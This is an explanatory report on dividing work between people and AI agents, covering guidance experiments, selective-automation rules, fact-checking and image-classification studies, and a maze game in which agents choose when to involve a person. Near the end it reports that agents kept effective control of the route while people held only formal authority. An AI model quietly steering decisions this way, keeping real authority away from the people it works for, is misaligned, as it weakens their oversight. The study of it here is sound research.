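| Involvement of the simulated person | Coding tasks solved (of 115) | Research tasks solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-and-forth exchange | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Prepared information volunteered at a fixed point | 63.5% | 70.0% |

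At the last step up, the agent solved 27 tasks that it had failed with the back-and-forth exchange, but failed 13 that it had previously solved. Among research tasks, almost as many got worse as got better. The gains are also partly due to the task design, because Wu and colleagues gave the simulated person information that the agent could get only by interacting. The experiment therefore shows how much guidance can help when the person knows something the agent needs, but not how often this happens at work.

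The agent also had to be able to use the help. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1-8B solved 1.7% of the coding tasks both on its own and with a simulated person who took 41% of the steps.

A strong agent may gain less from guidance. In *PaperClaw* (2026), another system for writing research papers, a guided run and an unguided run both scored 7.0, while another unguided run, which stalled before producing any results, scored 3.0. The developers conclude that guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. This conclusion fits the other results, but it is based on only a few papers on different topics.

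Some agents now need very little direction for long stretches. *Pando* (2026) describes a research agent that received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours, four of which only restarted it after interruptions. The most useful input was a general suggestion to try radical approaches, which moved the agent on from a series of small adjustments. The agent found the successful approach itself, and people did not point it towards any of its nine breakthroughs.

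Experts have also guided agents in much harder work. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published number theory proofs by a team of AI agents, including a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s. Radar Digital reported that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how far the agents would have got alone or with a less expert guide.

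### When guidance should win

The main advantage of guidance is that one instruction can improve many decisions. Suppose the manager is responsible for 400 products, each ordered weekly. A good instruction takes her half an hour to write and affects four weeks of orders, or 1,600 in total. If it adds only 10 cents of profit per order, it earns the shop $160. In the same half hour, she could review ten orders at three minutes each. Even if each review added $5, the shop would gain only $50.

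With only one product, reviewing orders earns more than giving an instruction. The instruction affects four orders and earns 40 cents, while reviewing those four orders takes 12 minutes and earns $20. The classroom ordering game was like this, which may be one reason guidance showed no sign of improving on the model alone. A shop with hundreds of similar products would be a better test of guidance.

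Mistakes multiply in the same way. If the agent misreads the instruction and loses 10 cents per order, the shop loses $160 before the next pause. Guidance therefore needs an agent that can turn words into sensible quantities and adapt when conditions change. The manager could reduce the risk by asking the agent to show its next few orders before applying a new instruction to all 400 products.

As agents improve, they will increasingly know how to do the work, so advice on how to do it should become less valuable. Advice on what to aim for should stay valuable for longer, because an agent can't learn from past sales that the shop will close for repairs in August, or that the owner would rather turn away a few customers than hold a clearance sale. This matches the division of work in Claude Code, where people mostly decide what to do and the agent mostly decides how.

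Guidance also suits decisions where the shop can absorb a few errors between pauses. If a single wrong order could bankrupt the shop, the manager should approve such orders herself, however good her instructions are.

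## Assigning whole cases to the AI or to the person

In *selective automation*, the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. A manager does this when she approves the riskiest orders herself and leaves the others to the agent. Nobody can replace the AI's correct answers with wrong ones on the cases it keeps, and the person has more time for the others. But someone has to choose which cases go where before anyone knows the right answers.

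### Comparing the AI with the person

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method for deciding which cases go to the AI and which to the person when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the shop's AI estimates the probability that a late delivery is lost. The method needs this estimate to be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that about 90% of the deliveries it rates at 0.9 are lost. If the AI's raw scores aren't calibrated, the shop can replace each score with the share of past deliveries with that score that were lost.

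If *x* is the calibrated probability of "lost", an AI that decides alone is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), because it gives the more likely answer. When *x* is 0.9, it answers "lost" and is right 90% of the time. When *x* is 0.2, it answers "not lost" and is right 80% of the time. When *x* is 0.5, it is guessing and is right half the time.

Now suppose the AI tells a person the probability and leaves the decision to them. *V*(*x*) is how often people are right when they have been told *x*. They may know something the AI doesn't, but they may also misjudge what they know. The rule is to automate a case when

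max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

and to give it to a person otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues estimated *V*(*x*) in an experiment where people judged whether statements were true.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person told the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
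| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI |
| 0.90 | 90% | Less than 90% | AI |

When the AI's probability is 0.5, giving the case to a person adds 12 percentage points. People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the AI should decide alone at 0.9.

Automation improves accuracy here only because people departed from the AI's answer too often when it was confident.

The shape of *V*(*x*) also shows how much to tell people about the cases they do get. Suppose half the statements have a probability of 0.24 and half have 0.81. People who see the exact probabilities are right about 76% of the time on average, compared with about 63% for people who know only that the average is about 0.53. In the experiment, *V*(*x*) was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends, so exact probabilities were best. They might not be best if confident advice made people much more careless.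 People did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 0.5, but the benefit of the extra information outweighed the loss of effort.

### The assumption behind the method

An organisation can use *V*(*x*) to predict how well an arrangement will work before trying it, assuming that the AI's message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys. For example, people must do equally well whether they hear "0.7" or "either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances", because both messages amount to a probability of 0.7. The wording of the message must not affect their accuracy either.

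The assumption can fail when the person and the AI use the same evidence. Suppose the manager and the AI both read the supplier's tracking page. If the page is blank, the AI reports 0.5 and the manager can only guess, so she is right half the time. If the page always gives the answer but the AI reports only that half of all late deliveries are lost, the manager again gets 0.5 from the AI, but she is always right because she has read the page.

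In the fact-checking experiment, people and the AI had fairly separate information. The correlation between people's unaided judgements and the AI's was 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. The main test of the assumption was whether predictions based on *V*(*x*) came true.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. For every statement, they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no web access. Agarwal and colleagues used this first stage to estimate *V*(*x*).

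They used the estimate to design several arrangements and predict their accuracy. In September 2024, 2,000 other people tried five arrangements, judging eight statements in each. The table also includes the AI alone and shows the average time people spent, converted to hours per 1,000 statements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | People's time per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
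| People without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 13.4 hours |
| AI advice on every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% | 12.4 hours |
| Advice on every statement, in three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 12.4 hours |
| AI alone | – | 73.3% | None |
| Confident cases automated, no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 4.5 hours |
| Confident cases automated, advice on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 5.6 hours |

Giving people AI advice on every statement improved their accuracy by 3.5 points but still left them slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about was more accurate and took people less than half as much time. The best arrangement achieved complementarity, beating the AI alone by 1.6 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

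Whether the 1.6-point gain is worthwhile depends on the cost of staff and of errors. Compared with the AI alone, automating the confident cases and having people judge the rest without advice produces 14 more correct answers per 1,000 statements for 4.5 hours of work, or about 19 minutes for each extra correct answer. Adding advice takes another hour and produces about two more correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The advice added little because people saw only the statements the AI was unsure about, and being given a score of 0.45 or 0.6 doesn't help much.

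All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest miss was for people without AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements the AI was confident about were also a little easier for people, which slightly violates the assumption. People with advice on every statement did 1.2 points worse than in the first stage, but the arrangement was the same in both stages, so a violated assumption can't explain the drop. Together, the misses are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but they are too small to change the main conclusions.

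A more demanding test used the three-level advice, in which people saw only 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81. Earlier research often assumes that people are equally accurate on a given case whatever the AI's advice. Under that assumption, predicted accuracy would have been 61% at the lowest level and 74% at the highest. The *V*(*x*) method predicted 73% and 79%, and people scored 73% and 78%.

### Why people did worse than a confident AI

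Someone who overrules a confident AI may trust the AI too little or trust their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing people's judgements with and without the AI's probability, and found that people mostly overrated their own information. Statements that people called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they called definitely true were false 16% of the time.

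In a simple version of their model, a person combines the two sources like this:

final odds = (AI's odds)^*b* × (odds from the person's own information)^*c*.

If the two sources are independent and the person weighs them correctly, *b* and *c* are both 1. The fact-checkers had a *b* of 0.8 and a *c* of 1.6. Suppose a statement is initially as likely to be true as false. The AI gives it an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1), while the person's own search points to 30% (odds of 3 to 7). With the correct weights, the final odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a 63% chance. With the fact-checkers' weights, the odds are about 0.78 to 1, a 44% chance, so the person rejects the statement and overrules the AI.

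Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. An earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and others found the opposite pattern among professional radiologists, whose *b* was 0.26 and *c* was 0.87. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate theirs but are more open to advice. An organisation should therefore find out which problem its staff have before training them to trust the AI more.

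Exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by telling people 1.0 whenever the true probability is at least 0.75, would raise predicted accuracy only while people took the numbers at face value. In that case, the researchers calculated, advice on every statement would give 74.7% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for honest advice. Once people learned what the numbers really meant, accuracy would drop to 73.3%.

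The method covers only systems in which information goes from the AI to the person, so it leaves out those that collect a person's judgement first and then combine it with the AI's, such as a tie-break between independent judgements. To see how much accuracy this might sacrifice, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical rule that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's as well as possible. It was right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best arrangement they had tested. But the people had already seen the AI's probability, so this result doesn't show how well fully independent judgements would have combined.

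### What a stronger AI changes

In the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They ran the new model on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with their existing *V*(*x*), so they didn't need to recruit anyone.

| AI | AI alone | Advice on every statement | Best division of cases | Share given to people |
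|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the stronger model, people still handle about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of these statements have probabilities close to 0.33 or 0.69, where a person is only slightly more accurate than the AI. Requiring a person to make every decision would now be 3.4 points worse than leaving everything to the AI.

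The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol exactly as people in 2024 responded to one from GPT-4o. This assumption is least certain when the model has web access, because the model can then find the same pages as the people, and the method works less well when both have the same evidence.

The statements' official answers also contain errors. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all such disagreements, the model would be wrong on only about 5% of statements. Some of the cases still assigned to people might have no clear answer.

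### How far this applies to other tasks

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a task where almost all the evidence is online. If the manager can ring the supplier and find out for certain whether a delivery is lost, she will be right nearly every time, even when the AI's estimate is 0.9. Ringing could then be worthwhile even when the AI's confidence is fairly high. The method still works, but the shop has to measure *V*(*x*) with its own staff and cases. Agarwal and colleagues also used politically neutral statements, so their numbers might not apply to fact-checking a politician's speech, where people may want a particular answer to be true.

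The best division also depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose treating a lost delivery as merely late costs the shop four times as much as reordering stock that then turns up. The AI should then answer "lost" whenever the probability of a loss is above 0.2, because answering "late" would have a higher expected cost. The expected cost of its decisions is now highest around 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the manager's help is likely to be most valuable there. Agarwal and colleagues' method allows for this if the shop measures the cost of errors instead of counting them.

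Automation also removes a person's chance to notice when a confident AI starts to fail. If a supplier changes its tracking system and only 60% of the deliveries the AI rates at 0.9 are now lost, the AI will make four times as many errors on them, and the manager won't see any of those errors. The shop could send her a random sample of the automated cases and use the results to recalibrate the AI.

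Advice may be more useful in some tasks than it was in fact-checking. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) studied how to divide cases between people and AI when staff time is limited. Using data from an experiment in which people classified images, they found that it was best for the AI to classify the relatively easy images alone, for people to classify the relatively difficult ones without AI, and for the AI to advise people on images where both were about equally good.

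Their appendix, *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, gives a condition for when automation beats advice. In words, automation is better when

(odds that the AI is right) ÷ (odds that the person is right alone) > (how often the person rejects wrong advice) ÷ (how often the person rejects right advice).

In the pooled experiments on recommendation mode, people rejected the AI's advice in 80% of cases where only they were right and in 66% of cases where only the AI was right, a ratio of about 1.2. At these rates, if a person is right 70% of the time alone, automation is best when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, and the person does best without advice when the AI is right less than about 58% of the time. Advice is best only between these two points. This calculation assumes that the person is equally accurate on every kind of case and that the AI's errors are independent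 of theirs.

### Letting people assign the cases

In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers set the rule in advance. An organisation could instead let its staff decide which cases to hand to the AI, or let the AI decide which to hand to staff. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared these two options and found that only letting the AI decide improved on the AI working alone.

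In the first experiment in the 2019 manuscript *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, 449 people recruited online each classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten possible answers. One group could also press a button to hand an image to an AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers.

| Who classified the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
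| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could hand images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could hand images to people | 87.0% |

The AI handed over an image whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This simplifies the *V*(*x*) rule by using one number for people's accuracy instead of a different number for each level of the AI's confidence. Accuracy with the 71.7% threshold came close to the 89.9% that would have been achieved by always choosing whichever of the two, AI or person, was right. Of the 146 people paired with the AI, only three ended up with a lower score than the AI alone.

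Fügener and colleagues calculated the AI's result afterwards, by combining its answers with those of people who had classified all 100 images, so nobody actually received only the images that were hard for the AI. People who did might concentrate more because the work is more interesting, or they might tire sooner. Some evidence suggests that the arrangement also works in practice. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites work by Hemmer and colleagues in which having an AI hand tasks to people improved both performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew that the AI was assigning the tasks.

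People who could hand images to the AI did only slightly better than people who couldn't, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). To find out why, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group received no further instructions. The researchers advised a second group to hand over every image they rated below 4. For a third group, the system handed over those images automatically.

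| Instructions | Images handed to the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 74.8% |
| Advice on when to hand over | 34% | 76.7% |
| Automatic handover | 34% | 77.5% |

People handed over more than twice as many images once they had a rule, so they were willing to use the AI. But even automatic handover only raised their performance to about the level of the AI alone. The rule depended on people knowing which images they would get wrong, and they didn't know this for hard images. Among images that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, people's certainty had no clear relationship to difficulty. The fact-checkers similarly overrated their own information.

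Telling people after each image whether they and the AI had been right didn't help. In an experiment with 289 people, those who got this feedback handed over 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% for those who didn't, and accuracy hardly differed. A later paper, *Enhancing AI Use*, found that feedback on whether the AI had been right helped when people also saw the AI's certainty before deciding whether to hand over a task. People who saw both handed over more tasks, chose them better and performed better, while either one alone had no benefit or did harm. With both, people could use the certainty to judge what to expect from the AI on each task, and learn from the outcomes whether to believe it next time.

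An AI can also misjudge its own ability, especially on cases unlike those in its training. Fügener and colleagues tested this by lowering the resolution of the images, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People working alone were right 48% of the time. If the AI had handed people every image where its estimated chance of being right was below 50%, the two together would have been right about 63% of the time. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the results, but almost any threshold would have made the two together more accurate than either alone.

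Letting the AI assign cases gives it some control over which cases people decide. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge this loss of control, but suggest that the AI could act like an assistant who clears away routine work. An organisation can keep authority over the assignment rule by setting the threshold and listing cases that must always go to a person, such as those where the law requires it.

### Agents that choose when to involve a person

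In the image and fact-checking experiments, a fixed rule assigned each case. Today's agents can make this choice themselves, several times during a task. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues used a maze game to test whether agents choose sensibly.

An agent and a person each controlled one figure in a small maze, and they won if either figure reached the target within ten turns. Only one figure could move per turn. Each turn, the agent could move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without recommending a direction. The agent had a map of the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

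Li and colleagues varied who started closer to the target. The shorter route was always five moves and the longer one seven. They also tested how well each model solved mazes alone, to distinguish a model that involved the person for a good reason from one that couldn't find the way itself. The last three columns show how often each model gave the first move to the person.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Agent closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
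|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models gave the person about 80% of first moves when the person was closer, and almost none otherwise. Command R, an older and much weaker model, involved the person no more often when doing so would have helped than when it would not. Averaged over the three starting positions, it gave the person 42.5% of first moves, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Command R and its partner finished fewer than half of the mazes even when the person was closer, so how often an agent involves the person is not enough to judge how well it collaborates.

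GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen sometimes moved their own figure first when the person was closer, but these mistakes had little effect. Both models gave the person nearly all the moves over the whole game and finished every maze. When the person was closer, GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 5.5 turns and Qwen took 5.2.

None of the models gave the person the first move without recommending a direction. The person could ignore the recommendation but, with only a partial view of the maze, had little reason to. The agents mostly used the person's position and kept control of the route, so the person usually had formal authority over the move but little real authority.

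The four human players co-wrote the paper and knew what the experiment was about. Each played 120 games, 480 in total. Li and colleagues present the results as a description of these four models. Only one of the models was weak, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to ability. The models also had different reasoning settings.

The person's advantage was unusually easy to recognise in the maze, because an agent could work out from the map who was closer. This would be harder for the shop's agent, which can't see that the supplier rang the manager this morning. It would have to ask her about a delivery without knowing whether she has anything to add.
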